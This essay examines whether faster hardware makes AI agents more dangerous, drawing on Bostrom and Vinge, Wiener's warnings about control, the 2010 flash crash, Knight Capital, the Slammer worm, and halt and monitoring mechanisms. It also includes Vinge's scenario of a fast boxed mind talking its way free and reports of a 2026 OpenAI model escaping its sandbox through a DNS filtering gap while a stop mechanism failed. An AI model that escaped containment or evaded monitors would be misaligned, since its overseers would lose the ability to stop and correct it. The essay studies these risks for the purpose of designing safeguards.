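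Chess has an optimal strategy too, searching every line of play to the end of the game, but no computer can do a search that large. More computing power therefore brings a chess program closer to perfect play, but the program never reaches it. Hutter shows that whether this looks like an explosion depends on the scale used to measure intelligence. Let I be a program's intelligence at chess, with I = 1 for perfect play. A rise from 0.99 to 0.999 is a small step. On the scale 1/(1 − I), the same step goes from 100 to 1,000, and perfect play is at infinity. He finds the original scale more plausible because a program at 0.999 is only slightly worse than a perfect one.

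The game itself limits how well anyone can play tic-tac-toe, so a slow person who knows the strategy never loses to the fastest machine. The dog's chess is limited by the dog's own mind, since an opponent with a better program can play better. Hutter thinks the real world is vastly richer than chess and doubts that people are near the limit of what is possible in it, though he can't rule it out. Tic-tac-toe proves that speed can grow without any gain in ability, but it doesn't show how soon that happens outside simple games.

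### The scrap-paper argument

In the message that started the 1997 exchange, Bostrom gave a reason to think that a fast human mind might have no limit of its own. His argument relies on the *Turing machine*, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape by following a fixed table of rules. A *universal* Turing machine can imitate any other Turing machine if its tape contains that machine's rules.

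1. A person of normal intelligence can act as a universal Turing machine, given enough scrap paper, time and patience.
2. By Church's thesis, a Turing machine can compute anything that a mechanical procedure can compute.
3. What a brain does is computable in this sense, and so is what a superintelligence would do.
4. A fast enough person could therefore be a superintelligence, provided that she ran the right program.

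Bostrom thought the argument would work even for dogs. In his scheme, trainers teach twenty poodles to respond to coloured lights by pushing with a paw. Their uploaded minds then carry out the steps of a Turing machine on an enormous computer. Bored dogs make mistakes, but they don't all get bored at once, so the majority's answer is used and any dog that disagrees gets a virtual electric shock. In his reply of 6 October 1997, he agreed that the message was "rather silly", but he had hoped it would start a discussion.

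The majority vote addresses a real problem, inaccuracy, that human calculators also have. Turing (1950) remarked in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* that a man pretending to be a machine would give himself away by his slowness and inaccuracy in arithmetic. Running him faster would not make him more accurate.

The replies mostly disputed Bostrom's conclusion rather than the premises. Yudkowsky answered that the program would be superintelligent, whether a human, a dog or a computer carried out its steps. Bostrom conceded that only the whole system would be superintelligent. Finney made the more damaging objection that anyone who can give the person a superintelligent program already has a superintelligence, and could run it much better on a computer. (A person running at a million times normal speed who writes down one step per second of her own time completes a million steps a second.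 An ordinary processor is about a thousand times faster.) Finney wrote that the interesting question is how hard it would be to create the program.

Let P(d, x) be the answer a person reaches when given instructions d and a problem x. The argument shows that for every computable function f there are some instructions d such that P(d, x) = f(x) for every problem x. To match a superintelligence on her own, she would have to reach f(x) from x alone, which means finding d herself, and the argument gives no reason to think she would. Finney's average person could work through the equations of general relativity if someone wrote out every step, but he doubted that such a person would ever discover the theory.

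Finney then dropped the scrap paper from the question and asked whether a person whose mind a genie had sped up a millionfold would become a superintelligence through their own reasoning. Bostrom said yes, provided the person was motivated enough, had some way to cope with the slowness of the senses, and had already learned a universal intelligence algorithm. But that algorithm is what the person was supposed to find. Bostrom defended the assumption by guessing that such an algorithm might fit on the back of an envelope. Simulating evolution on enough hardware might be one. Sullivan thought people already knew the recipe: try many things, keep what works best and repeat.

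A search like that needs a way to recognise success. In his message of 7 October 1997, Bostrom pointed out that nobody could judge every candidate by hand, and that intelligence is hard to turn into a formal test. A search that rewarded high scores on one IQ test would produce networks that could answer that test's questions but do little else. The owner who picks one of ten bug fixes has the same problem on a smaller scale.

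Even with a perfect test, blind search would take too long. There are 2^100, or about 10^30, possible sets of instructions that are 100 bits long, roughly the length of a twelve-letter word. A fast person who tried a million a second would need about 4 × 10^16 years to try them all. Evolution searches less blindly, but simulating it takes a lot of computation. Finney estimated that simulating enough of the biosphere would be about 10,000 to 100,000 times harder than simulating the brains alone, in a passage that Bostrom quoted on 10 October 1997.

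Language models can now use a working version of the scrap paper. Schuurmans (2023), in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, notes that a deterministic model that reads only a limited length of text is equivalent to a *finite automaton*, a machine with a fixed number of states. Running the model faster does not change this. When he gave Flan-U-PaLM 540B an external read-write memory, it could simulate a universal Turing machine exactly, with no change to its weights. *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024) extends the result to a model without outside help, which uses its own unbounded output as memory and follows 2,027 rules.

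The extra power came from memory, not speed, and the researchers supplied the instructions. Flan-U-PaLM can now, in principle, run any better model that has appeared since, but that is no reason to expect it to invent one. The results still count against a crude version of the bounded view, because they show that a program that can do very little in one step can do a great deal over many steps if it stores its results and has a good procedure. People sometimes find new procedures and write them down, so it is much harder to tell what a human could never work out than what a dog could never work out.

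### New abilities and new risks

Vinge's dog appears in a passage about whether people could keep a superhuman mind locked up. In the same passage, he argues that speed could let even a mind with only human abilities escape. He asks readers to imagine being confined to their house, with limited data access to the outside, by masters who think a million times more slowly. He thinks that over some years of their own time, the prisoners could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set them free. Three years for the prisoners would be about a minute and a half for the masters.

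Vinge's prisoner has years to think about one problem, so his example combines speed with extra thought. A thief who never stops to think shows the effect of speed more clearly. He tries the 10,000 combinations of a lock in order, one per second, and a guard passes every hour. If he starts as soon as the guard has gone, he can make 3,600 attempts and has a 36% chance of opening the lock before the guard returns. At ten times the speed, he can try every combination in under 17 minutes and is certain to succeed. His method hasn't changed, and he can't open any lock that he couldn't have opened before with enough time, but the risk of a theft has almost tripled.

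Running faster can make a policy more dangerous without giving it new abilities, because the risk of harm in a given period depends on how many attempts fit into that period and who might interrupt them. The claim that speed adds no new abilities is about what a mind could do with unlimited time, so it holds only for tasks without a deadline. Yampolskiy gives the example of the Intel 286, an old processor that is too slow for live speech recognition but could do it if it ran faster.

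Walsh expects "even quite limited AI" to have a large impact on war, although he rejects the idea of runaway intelligence. Hutter warns that a growing mass of computers could threaten people by competing with them for resources, even if no single computer became more efficient. He assumes, though, that the minds on those computers are already superior to ours. Some programs, such as a perfect tic-tac-toe player that can only mark squares, are harmless at any speed because none of their actions can hurt anyone.

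How much harm a faster program can do depends largely on whether the people around it speed up as well. In Hutter's example, a mind and its surroundings speed up together, and nothing changes as long as there is no outside clock. The guard's hourly round is such a clock. If the guard also came round ten times as often, the thief's chance would fall back to 36%.

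## The view that speed is dangerous because people cannot step in

The guard can stop a cleverer thief if he comes back in time, but a faster thief makes that less likely. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), made a general argument about this kind of timing. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) warned that people may lose effective control of their machines simply because human action is slow, just as a car may hit a wall before its driver has seen it and braked.

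Wiener wrote that, over a limited range of tasks, machines act far faster and more precisely than people and can outperform them without being more intelligent. People might understand everything such a machine does, but only long after it has finished the task, when their criticism no longer helps.

Wiener added that people need both a means of stopping the machine and a way to know when to use it. He compared people without that knowledge to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles work but who falls over because he can't sense where his limbs are. His other example is a bottle factory programmed for maximum output. The owner goes bankrupt on unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. The factory is slow by the standards of a computer, but bottles pile up faster than news about sales comes in, so the speed that matters is speed relative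 to feedback.

Wiener concluded that if a machine's action is "so fast and irrevocable" that nobody can interfere in time, its owners had better be sure they gave it the right purpose. He was thinking mostly of machines that learn, such as a draughts program that could beat its programmer after ten to twenty hours of play. But his point about timing also applies to fixed programs, and three well-documented accidents illustrate it.

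### The flash crash of May 2010

On 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered within 36 minutes. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) studies the trading records of the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index. For the order of events, it quotes the official report by the staffs of two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

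At 2:32 pm on May 6, 2010, when markets were already nervous, a mutual fund company started an automated program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to make up 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. Over the next 13 minutes the contract lost 5.1%. At 2:45:28 the Chicago exchange's software automatically paused trading in it for five seconds. Prices then steadied, and by 3:08 the contract had recovered almost all of its loss. Many individual shares did worse. Between 2:40 and 3:00, traders and their programs made over 20,000 trades, in more than 300 securities, at prices at least 60% away from those of 2:40. The Dow Jones index was at one point down 1,010 points, or about 9%, on the day, according to *What Happened on May 6th?* (2010) by CME Group, which owns the exchange.

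The selling program followed its instructions, but its pace depended on trading volume. Volume per minute during the crash was nearly eight times what it had been earlier in the day, so a rule that sells 9% of the volume would sell almost eight times as fast. High volume does not always mean many willing buyers, however. Kirilenko and colleagues identified 16 accounts of high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within seconds or less. In the 14 seconds or so before the pause, these accounts traded over 27,000 contracts, about 49% of the total, while their combined holdings changed by only about 200. Much of the time they were passing contracts to one another.

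The fast programs seem to have followed more or less their usual policy. On the day of the crash they sold off an average of about 0.5% of their holdings per second, the same as on the three days before. Kirilenko and colleagues remark that nobody could pick out the day of the crash from a graph of these holdings with the dates and prices removed. The programs' share of trading fell that day, but a fixed policy can produce different actions when prices behave differently. Kirilenko and colleagues conclude that high-frequency trading did not cause the crash but made it worse.

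Most of the harm therefore came from one very large sale and how quickly other programs reacted to it. There was no obvious fault, and the fast traders ran different programs, but their strategies were similar enough to push prices the same way. The crash was not a catastrophe. Kirilenko and colleagues think that events like this shake some people's confidence but probably have little effect on the market's ability to allocate money and risk.

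### Knight Capital in August 2012

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US shares. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement with the SEC, gives the agency's findings on Knight's accident, most of which the firm neither admitted nor denied.

In July 2012 Knight was installing new code on the eight servers that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. A technician forgot one server. It still held old code that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new type of order carried the setting that switched the old code on. The old code was originally able to count the shares it bought or sold and stop when the customer's order was complete. But Knight moved the counter elsewhere in 2005 and never retested the old code, which no longer stopped when an order was complete.

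On 1 August the faulty code took about 45 minutes to turn 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks, and Knight lost over $460 million. That is an average of about 1,500 trades and $170,000 in losses per second.

The accident began with a fault, without which Knight would have lost nothing at any speed, but speed determined the size of the loss. A clerk who placed one mistaken order per second for 45 minutes would have placed 2,700 orders, fewer than a thousandth of the trades that Knight's servers made. The SEC likewise remarks that the speed of automated trading can turn "an otherwise manageable error into an extreme event". Knight's staff also spread the fault to other copies of the system while looking for the cause. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which set off the old code on those as well.

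Knight's senior staff saw the unwanted shares piling up as soon as the market opened. They were held back by a lack of information, not by slow reactions like those of Wiener's driver. The shares landed in an account that also collected positions from other sources, so nobody could quickly tell where they came from. The monitoring screen did not show the account's limit, fell behind when trading was heavy, and could not stop orders. From 8:01 that morning, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the old code by name, but Knight had not designed these as alerts and people generally didn't read them.

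One could fairly object that Knight was careless and that its losses are weak evidence that speed is dangerous. The SEC's list of remedies starts with measures unrelated to speed, such as having a second technician check the installation. But companies will always make some mistakes of this kind, and a slower system would have given Knight's staff more time to find the faulty server before the money was gone.

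### Slammer and Code Red

A *worm* is a program that copies itself from one computer to another over a network. The Code Red worm infected more than 359,000 machines on 19 July 2001, and the number of infected machines doubled about every 37 minutes. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer SQL Worm* (2003) reports that the number of machines infected by Slammer, which appeared on 25 January 2003, doubled every 8.5 seconds at first. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that the worm infected more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes.

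Both worms chose internet addresses at random and tried to infect whatever was there. Code Red spent most of its time waiting for an answer after trying to open a connection to each address. Slammer fitted into a single packet of 404 bytes and needed no answer, so an infected machine could send out copies as fast as its internet connection allowed, which early on averaged about 4,000 per second. Slammer's targets were no better chosen than Code Red's, and mistakes in its random-number generator kept many copies from ever reaching large parts of the internet. The worms attacked different software, so the comparison is not quite one program at two speeds.

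Growing from one infected machine to 75,000, the minimum estimate for Slammer, takes about 16 doublings. That would take less than two and a half minutes at Slammer's rate of one doubling every 8.5 seconds, and about ten hours at Code Red's rate of one every 37 minutes. Real worms slow down as they run out of targets. Many network administrators began to block Slammer's traffic within an hour, which was quick, and they were lucky that the worm's packets were easy to recognise. The blocking relieved congested networks, but by then the worm had already infected almost every machine it could. At Code Red's pace, one infected machine would have become about three in that hour.

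Slower growth doesn't guarantee a better outcome, however. Administrators noticed Slammer because it flooded their networks, and hardly anyone would have noticed three infected machines. Code Red, the slower worm, probably infected more machines in the end. The number of vulnerable machines limited the harm either worm could do, regardless of its speed.

The Slammer worm exploited a fault in Microsoft's database software, which an overlong message could make run an attacker's instructions. Microsoft had released a repair about six months earlier, but many owners hadn't installed it. The worm spread by copying itself to machines that all ran copies of the same flawed software. After about three minutes, the worm's copies were sending over 55 million packets per second and had begun to interfere with each other. Slammer carried no instructions to damage anything, but the congestion it caused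 led to cancelled flights, cash machine failures and the failure of data-entry terminals at an emergency call centre near Seattle.

### The same mistakes in less time, and more mistakes per day

Speed can affect how many failures happen, when they happen and how likely people are to catch them, and the three accidents mix these effects. To separate them, suppose an agent makes one harmful mistake per million actions on average, with each mistake independent of the others.

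Its owner first gives it a job that takes a million actions. At one action per second, the job takes eleven and a half days. At 100 per second, it takes less than three hours. She should expect one mistake in either case. Suppose she needs half an hour to notice a mistake and correct it. In that time the slow agent will take 1,800 more actions and the fast agent will take 180,000, some of which may build on the mistake. If the fast agent makes its mistake in the last half hour, it will finish the job before she can correct it. She will therefore catch fewer of the fast agent's mistakes in time.

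Next, she keeps the agent busy all day. At one action per second, it takes 86,400 actions, and the formula for repeated runs gives about an 8.3% chance of at least one mistake. At 100 actions per second, it takes 8.64 million actions, and the chance is 99.98%, with between eight and nine mistakes on an average day. There are more mistakes because the agent does more work. 100 slow agents, or equally careless people, would make as many doing the same work. Speed is to blame only in that it makes the extra work worth doing.

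She could also run 100 copies at one action per second each. If their mistakes are independent, the result for the day is the same as with one fast agent. However, the copies could all meet the same conditions at the same moment, so that when one makes a mistake, they all do. Nothing would then go wrong on 92% of days, and at least 100 mistakes would arrive together on the other 8%. The average number of mistakes per day would be the same, but a person who could deal with nine over a day may be unable to deal with 100 in one second.

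The advantage of a shared flaw is that a single correction repairs every copy. Microsoft needed only one patch for all the machines that Slammer infected. But the correction helps only if the copies receive it before they encounter the trigger.

### Testing for rare failures

An owner who knew that her agent failed once in a million actions could plan for it, but she usually has to estimate the rate from far fewer tests. If she tests this agent on 10,000 actions, she has a 99% chance of seeing no mistakes.

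If the true mistake rate is about 3/n, the formula for repeated runs gives a 5% chance that n trials are all clean. So after 10,000 clean trials, she can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 3 in 10,000. At that upper limit, a machine taking one action per second would make a mistake roughly every 55 minutes, and one taking 100 actions per second would make a mistake roughly every 33 seconds. A test that was adequate for the slow machine may therefore be inadequate for the fast one, even though both run the same policy.

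Speed also helps the tester. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below one in a million, she needs three million trials without a failure. These take five weeks at one per second and a little over eight hours at 100 per second. This assumes that the tests are as varied as real use and do not have to wait for anything outside the machine.

Testers can sometimes learn more from each trial of a language model by using its token probabilities to calculate how likely a harmful answer was, even when the model did not give it. They can then extrapolate from the riskiest requests in a small sample to the riskiest among millions. These forecasts help testers decide how much use is safe, but they depend on the sample resembling real use. No sample of ordinary orders would have revealed the old code on Knight's eighth server, because ordinary orders didn't switch it on.

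### How many actions before a halt

Once something has gone wrong, the important number is how much the machine does before it stops. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks every research job at the company in which a model produces output, and that can halt the output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop the job. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), includes the same figure among the safety measures that OpenAI set out on 18 November 2026 in *Managing frontier AI risk*.

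According to a Chinese report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), each job needs permission each time it requests more output from a model. The 35-second delay comes from a cache, a temporary store of earlier answers, in the part of the system that checks these permissions, so it has little to do with human reactions. OpenAI is working to shorten the delay and wants the halt to be immediate.

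The following table applies the 35 seconds to the invented agent. The last column adds ten minutes for a person to notice the problem and decide what to do.

| Actions per second | Chance of a mistake in a day | Actions in 35 seconds | Actions in 10 minutes and 35 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.3% | 35 | 635 |
| 10 | 58% | 350 | 6,350 |
| 100 | 99.98% | 3,500 | 63,500 |
| 1,000 | over 99.99% | 35,000 | 635,000 |

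At one mistake per million actions, even 3,500 more actions are unlikely to include a second mistake. The number of extra actions matters when one failure makes all the later actions harmful, as at Knight. At its average rate, Knight would have made about 52,000 trades and lost $6 million in 35 seconds, which is about 1.3% of its actual loss. A program that copies itself is worse, because the number of actions per second also grows during the delay. In 35 seconds, Slammer's early growth would have multiplied the number of infected machines by about 17.

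Most coding agents today act much more slowly than this. The agent in the earlier example, which takes 40 seconds per step even with a fast model, would complete at most one step before the halt. But one step can start a script that carries out thousands of actions by itself. Control Room halts the model's output, so a script that is already running may need to be stopped separately.

### What happened at OpenAI in 2026

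Accidents with AI agents so far are better evidence that controls can fail than that speed makes them fail. In August 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI had paused some of its most advanced training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment it was supposed to run in. In a second escape, on 20 September, an internal research model got out of a restricted training environment through a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates internet names into addresses. OpenAI's stop mechanism then failed (TechSpot, *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*, 2026).

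The September escape fits Wiener's general concern about interference more closely than his point about slow human reactions. Finding a gap in a filter takes some ability, which is not the same as speed, and a broken stop mechanism would also fail against a slow program. Still, speed and a broken stop mechanism make each other worse, because people who find that the first switch doesn't work need time to reach for another, and a faster machine does more in that time.

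### Halts, limits and ways to undo

If speed is dangerous because people cannot step in, then changing the conditions around the machine should reduce the danger even if the machine's policy stays the same. The usual evidence is the flash crash, in which the E-mini stopped falling when trading paused for five seconds, although the pause did not change any trading program.

The five-second pause gave people hardly any time to think, so it probably didn't work by letting them step in. Kirilenko and colleagues suggest that such pauses help by stopping traders from racing ahead of one another and by gathering buyers and sellers for an orderly restart. They recommend short pauses followed by an auction. *Statement of Commissioner Bart Chilton Regarding Preliminary CFTC-SEC Staff Findings* calls for "deep breath mechanisms" in all markets. The SEC worked with the exchanges on pauses for single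 stocks whose prices moved too far. That seems sensible, since many individual shares went on falling after the E-mini had recovered. But one episode can't prove that the pause ended the fall, because buyers might have returned at those prices anyway.

A limit on the rate or total amount of action can be more precise than a general halt. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares collected, but had not connected it to anything that could stop orders. The mistaken positions eventually reached about $6.65 billion. If they grew at an even pace, they passed $2 million in less than a second. Without fixing or slowing the software, an automatic stop at that point would have reduced the loss to roughly $140,000, assuming the loss stayed in the same proportion to the shares held.

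An agent limited to one action per second loses most of the benefit of a fast machine. The owner can avoid much of this loss by limiting only the actions that she cannot undo. The agent can then read, calculate and write drafts at full speed, while payments and deletions go through slowly.

Wiener warned about actions that are both fast and irrevocable, and making actions reversible addresses the second problem. After the flash crash, the exchanges cancelled trades made at prices 60% or more away from the earlier ones. An owner can also delay the effects of actions. If an agent writes 100 payments per second and the bank holds each one for an hour, a mistake found within that hour costs nothing, however quickly the agent made it.

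A reviewer cannot read all 360,000 payments waiting at any given time, but she can check a sample. If a fault spoils 5% of them, a random sample of 100 has a 99.4% chance of including at least one bad payment. She will almost certainly miss a mistake that occurs once in a million payments. A delay combined with sampling therefore protects well against an accident like Knight's but poorly against rare single errors, which are dangerous only if one bad payment can do serious harm.

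### Defence at machine speed

Moore and colleagues saw no conceivable way for human administrators to respond to a worm as fast as Slammer, so they called for tools that detect and block worms without waiting for a person. Faster computers help such tools as much as they help the attacker.

How much this helps depends on how much of the delay people are responsible for. Let r be the number of actions per second, d the part of the delay that consists of computation, and h the part that people need. The machine takes r(d + h) actions before it stops. If both the agent and its monitor now run k times faster, the number becomes

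rk(d/k + h) = rd + rkh.

The first term doesn't depend on k, so a fully automatic monitor on equally fast hardware keeps up. The second grows in proportion to k. With r = 1, d = 5 seconds and h = 10 minutes, the agent takes 605 actions before the halt. At k = 100 it takes 60,005, all but five of them while people are deciding what to do. Any other delay that doesn't shrink with faster chips, such as the fixed lifetime of a cache, also belongs in the second term.

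OpenAI has automated part of the decision to step in, for this reason or a similar one. 凤凰网 reports that monitoring models inspect the reasoning and actions of models in training, and can raise an alarm or pause the job themselves, depending on the risk. If monitoring shows that a model in training has reached the internet, the job stops automatically, according to 日本時事新聞. Constantin (2026) reports the extra computing power required in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*. That is a considerable expense, but a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a tenfold or hundredfold gain in speed.

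Automatic defenders can make mistakes as fast as the programs they watch. Moore and colleagues point out that Slammer used a network port with little important traffic, so blocking it did little harm. If a worm had spread through the port for ordinary web traffic, blocking that port might have caused more disruption than the worm. A thousand copies of one monitor will all miss the same kind of failure, and a monitor built on the same model as the agent may miss exactly the failures the agent is prone to.

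A halt also helps only where stopping is safe. If Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, it blocks all requests for model output until it works again. This rule is reasonable for research jobs, which can resume the next day, but would be a poor one for software that is landing an aircraft, where the designers need a safe way to continue as well as a way to stop.

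## The view that extra speed becomes extra thought

The calculations about mistakes and halts assumed that an agent on a faster machine makes the same choices as before, only sooner. Slammer and Knight's faulty server behaved that way. But many programs run until a time limit, so on a faster machine they do more computation before each decision. People who hold this view think most programs are like this, so a faster chip usually leads to different decisions even when the owner leaves the program alone.

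### One program on two machines

In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), Russell and Subramanian set out a theory of agents that takes the machine's speed into account. A perfectly rational agent always takes the best action. No real machine can do this in a complicated world, because working out the best action takes time. They write that a chess program that searched far enough would choose the right move, but it might take 10^50 times too long.

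They describe an agent by its *agent function*, which maps everything the agent has observed up to a given moment to what it does at that moment. Doing nothing counts as an action, so the function also covers the time the agent spends thinking. A machine M runs a program l one tick at a time and can carry out a limited number of instructions per tick. Agent(l, M) is the agent function that results when M runs l.

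One program on two machines can therefore be two different agents. Suppose l needs 60 million instructions to choose a chess move. At a million instructions per second, it does nothing for a minute and then moves. At ten million, it makes the same move after six seconds. Suppose instead that l always searches for a minute. It then moves after a minute on either machine, but may choose a better move on the faster one. Agent(l, M) changes in both cases, so the notation alone doesn't distinguish lower latency from more deliberation. Hutter also found this distinction hard to make. A policy ignores timing, so it changes only if the move changes.

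To score an agent, Russell and Subramanian place it in an environment E and use a utility function U, which gives a number to the whole history of events that follows. The value of the program is

V(l, M, E) = U(the history of E when Agent(l, M) acts in it).

The designer chooses U, and the program need not contain it. If the agent might face several environments, V is the average over them, weighted by their probabilities.

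A program is *bounded optimal* for a machine M if no other program that runs on M has a higher value. A computer with eight megabytes of memory can hold 2^(2^26) different programs. Most of them can't play chess, but at least one gets the best expected results under tournament conditions. Nobody knows which program that is, and it might be a different one on a faster computer.

### Three rules and a deadline

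Russell and Subramanian illustrate these values with three decision rules. Each has a quality, which is the average reward for following its advice, and a running time:

- a quick rule with quality 0.2 that takes 2 seconds
- a middle rule with quality 0.5 that takes 5 seconds
- a slow rule with quality 0.7 that takes 7 seconds

The deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in the next ten seconds. When it arrives, the agent follows the best rule that has finished. If none has finished, the agent earns nothing.

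A program with only the middle rule finishes after 5 seconds. Half of all deadlines fall later, so its value is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. A program that runs all three rules in order finishes the quick rule after 2 seconds and the middle rule after 7. It would finish the slow rule after 14, which is too late. Its value is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5, which is also 0.25. No program made from these rules does better on M.

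On a machine k times faster, all the running times shrink by a factor of k but the deadline stays the same. The value of the middle rule alone becomes 0.5 − 0.25/k. The value of the full sequence becomes 0.7 − 0.53/k, once k is at least 1.4 and the slow rule has a chance to finish.

| Speed | Middle rule alone: answers in time | Value | Full sequence: answers in time | Average quality of its answers | Value |
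|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.25 | 80% | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 75% | 0.375 | 90% | 0.48 | 0.435 |
| 4 | 87.5% | 0.4375 | 95% | 0.60 | 0.5675 |
| No limit | 100% | 0.5 | 100% | 0.7 | 0.7 |

The program with one rule gains only because it misses fewer deadlines. Whenever it answers, it gives the same advice as before, with quality 0.5. The full sequence also misses fewer deadlines, but most of its gain comes from better decisions, because it reaches the slow rule more often. The two programs have the same average score on M, so comparing those scores would give no reason to expect one program to score so much higher than the other on faster hardware.

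The full sequence can't make a decision better than 0.7 at any speed, so the example does not contradict the view that a bounded program stays bounded. But it shows that a program's limit may be well above anything it has done on its present machine.

### What a faster machine can make up for

Russell and Subramanian use the sped-up machine, which they write as kM, to define a looser standard. A program is *asymptotically bounded optimal* if some fixed speed-up would make it as good as any program on the original machine. Let V*(l, M, n) be the lowest value that l gets on M in any environment of complexity n. The definition requires numbers k and n₀ such that

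V*(l, kM, n) ≥ V*(l′, M, n) for every program l′ and every n > n₀.

They also give a version that compares average values instead of worst cases, and the three rules show which programs qualify under it. The slow rule alone has a value of only 0.21 on M, because it usually finishes too late. But its value at speed k is 0.7 − 0.49/k, so a machine 9% faster would raise it to 0.25, the highest value any program achieves on M. The quick rule alone has a value of 0.16, and no speed-up can raise it above 0.2. Vinge's dog would likewise have a limit at chess that no speed-up could overcome.

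The definition speeds up the machine rather than letting the program run k times longer. The two are equivalent for a program that computes one answer and stops. But Russell and Subramanian point out in a footnote that their programs control their own running time and trade it against the quality of the answer, so nobody can just let them run longer. Slowing down the environment by a factor of k would also work, because the program would then complete k times as many steps between one event and the next, as it would on kM. They call this a less realistic version of the same idea, since an owner can buy a faster computer but can slow down the environment only if it is simulated.

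Designers can also build a program so that extra speed always becomes extra thought. Suppose they have good programs for fixed deadlines of 1, 2, 4, 8 seconds and so on. They can combine these into an anytime program by running them in order and keeping the best result so far. If the combined program is interrupted after t seconds, the last program to finish had a deadline of more than t/4. On a machine four times faster, the combined program's answer at any moment is therefore at least as good as the answer a program designed for that exact deadline would have given on the old machine.

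With the three rules, this method runs the quick rule twice, because nothing better fits into four seconds, and then runs the slow one. This combination is worth 0.16 on M, well below the best possible 0.25, and 0.5525 on 4M.

### Four kinds of limit

Whether a faster machine leaves a policy unchanged depends on what stops the program. A *step budget* limits how many operations or tokens the program can use, and a *clock budget* limits its running time, whether to seconds or days. An owner can apply either one to each decision or to a whole job.

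Suppose a machine takes 1,000 steps per second, and a program uses 10,000 steps, or ten seconds, for each of 100 decisions. The job takes a million steps and 1,000 seconds. The table shows what happens when the machine becomes ten times faster and the owner keeps one of these numbers as the limit.

| Limit | Steps per decision | Time per decision | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 steps per decision | 10,000 | 1 second | 100 decisions in 100 seconds |
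| 10 seconds per decision | 100,000 | 10 seconds | 100 decisions in 1,000 seconds |
| 1 million steps in total | 10,000, if divided as before | 1 second | 100 decisions in 100 seconds |
| 1,000 seconds in total | 10,000 to 100,000 | 1 to 10 seconds | 100 to 1,000 decisions in 1,000 seconds |

If a program takes a fixed number of steps per decision, faster hardware lets it make the same decisions sooner, provided that its surroundings don't change while it thinks. With a fixed ten seconds per decision, a program on hardware ten times as fast makes the same number of decisions but can deliberate ten times as much before each one, which helps only if it can use the extra deliberation.

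The effect of faster hardware is hardest to predict when the time limit covers the whole job, because the program has to divide the extra steps. *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems* gives the example of a newspaper company that receives its orders by midnight and then has five hours of computing time to improve the delivery routes of several fleets. One of the best plans is to spend three hours on one fleet and two on another. Finding the best division is hard even if the company knows in advance how much each hour of computing will save. A faster computer does more work in five hours, so the best division may change, and a fleet that used to get the default route may now get a better one.

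Whether a faster chip gives a machine more computation for each decision can depend on how much work people give it. In a simulation of a machine that reads addresses on letters, Russell and Subramanian assume that a neural network that runs for t seconds reads an address correctly with probability 1 − e^(−0.9t). Suppose a letter arrives every two seconds and the program always uses the largest network that will finish in time. It reads 83.5% of addresses correctly and misreads about 300 an hour. With a chip twice as fast and the same flow of letters, it reads 97.3% correctly and misreads about 50 an hour. But if the owner also doubles the flow of letters, the program can do only as much computation per letter as before. Its accuracy stays at 83.5%, and it misreads about 600 letters an hour.

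### Chess engines that play to the clock

In chess, the position does not change while a player thinks. If an engine thinks only on its own turn, doubling the time on its clock has the same effect as doubling the speed of its machine. Testers can therefore measure the value of extra speed by giving one of two identical engines more time.

The Chessprogramming wiki's *Match Statistics* describes a 2016 experiment in which Andreas Strangmüller had the engine Komodo 9.3 play itself, with one side given twice as much time as the other. He ran 3,000 games at each setting. When the two sides had 20 and 10 seconds for the whole game, plus a small bonus for each move, the extra time was worth 144 Elo points. The gain shrank with every further doubling, falling to 51 points at 43 minutes against 21. In *Doubling of time control*, a forum thread about the experiment, a contributor added up these gains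 and estimated that an engine would be 766 points stronger on a machine 256 times faster. This would mean an expected score of about 99%, although the fastest and slowest versions never played each other.

Other engines show a similar pattern. *Experiments*, a collection of short articles on computer chess, reports matches in which Stockfish 9, a leading free engine, also played itself. Doubling the time added 109 points at 15 seconds for 40 moves and 45 points at 20 minutes. The slower match had only 100 games, so its result could easily be off by 40 points. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* notes that the team behind Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had planned its hardware on the assumption that ten times the speed would add 200 points, or about 60 points per doubling.

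Blass, writing on a computer-chess forum, says the best engines now gain almost nothing from a doubling. Part of the decline comes from how chess is scored. In the Komodo games, the side with more time lost 4 to 6% of the games at every setting, but its share of wins fell from 45% to 19% as draws replaced them. The measured gain also depends on the openings. *Useful data*, a copy of a page of measurements by Stockfish's developers, puts Stockfish 17 ahead of Stockfish 14 by 164 points with lopsided openings but only 72 with ordinary ones. A small rating gain at long time limits is therefore weak evidence that the engine has stopped finding better moves.

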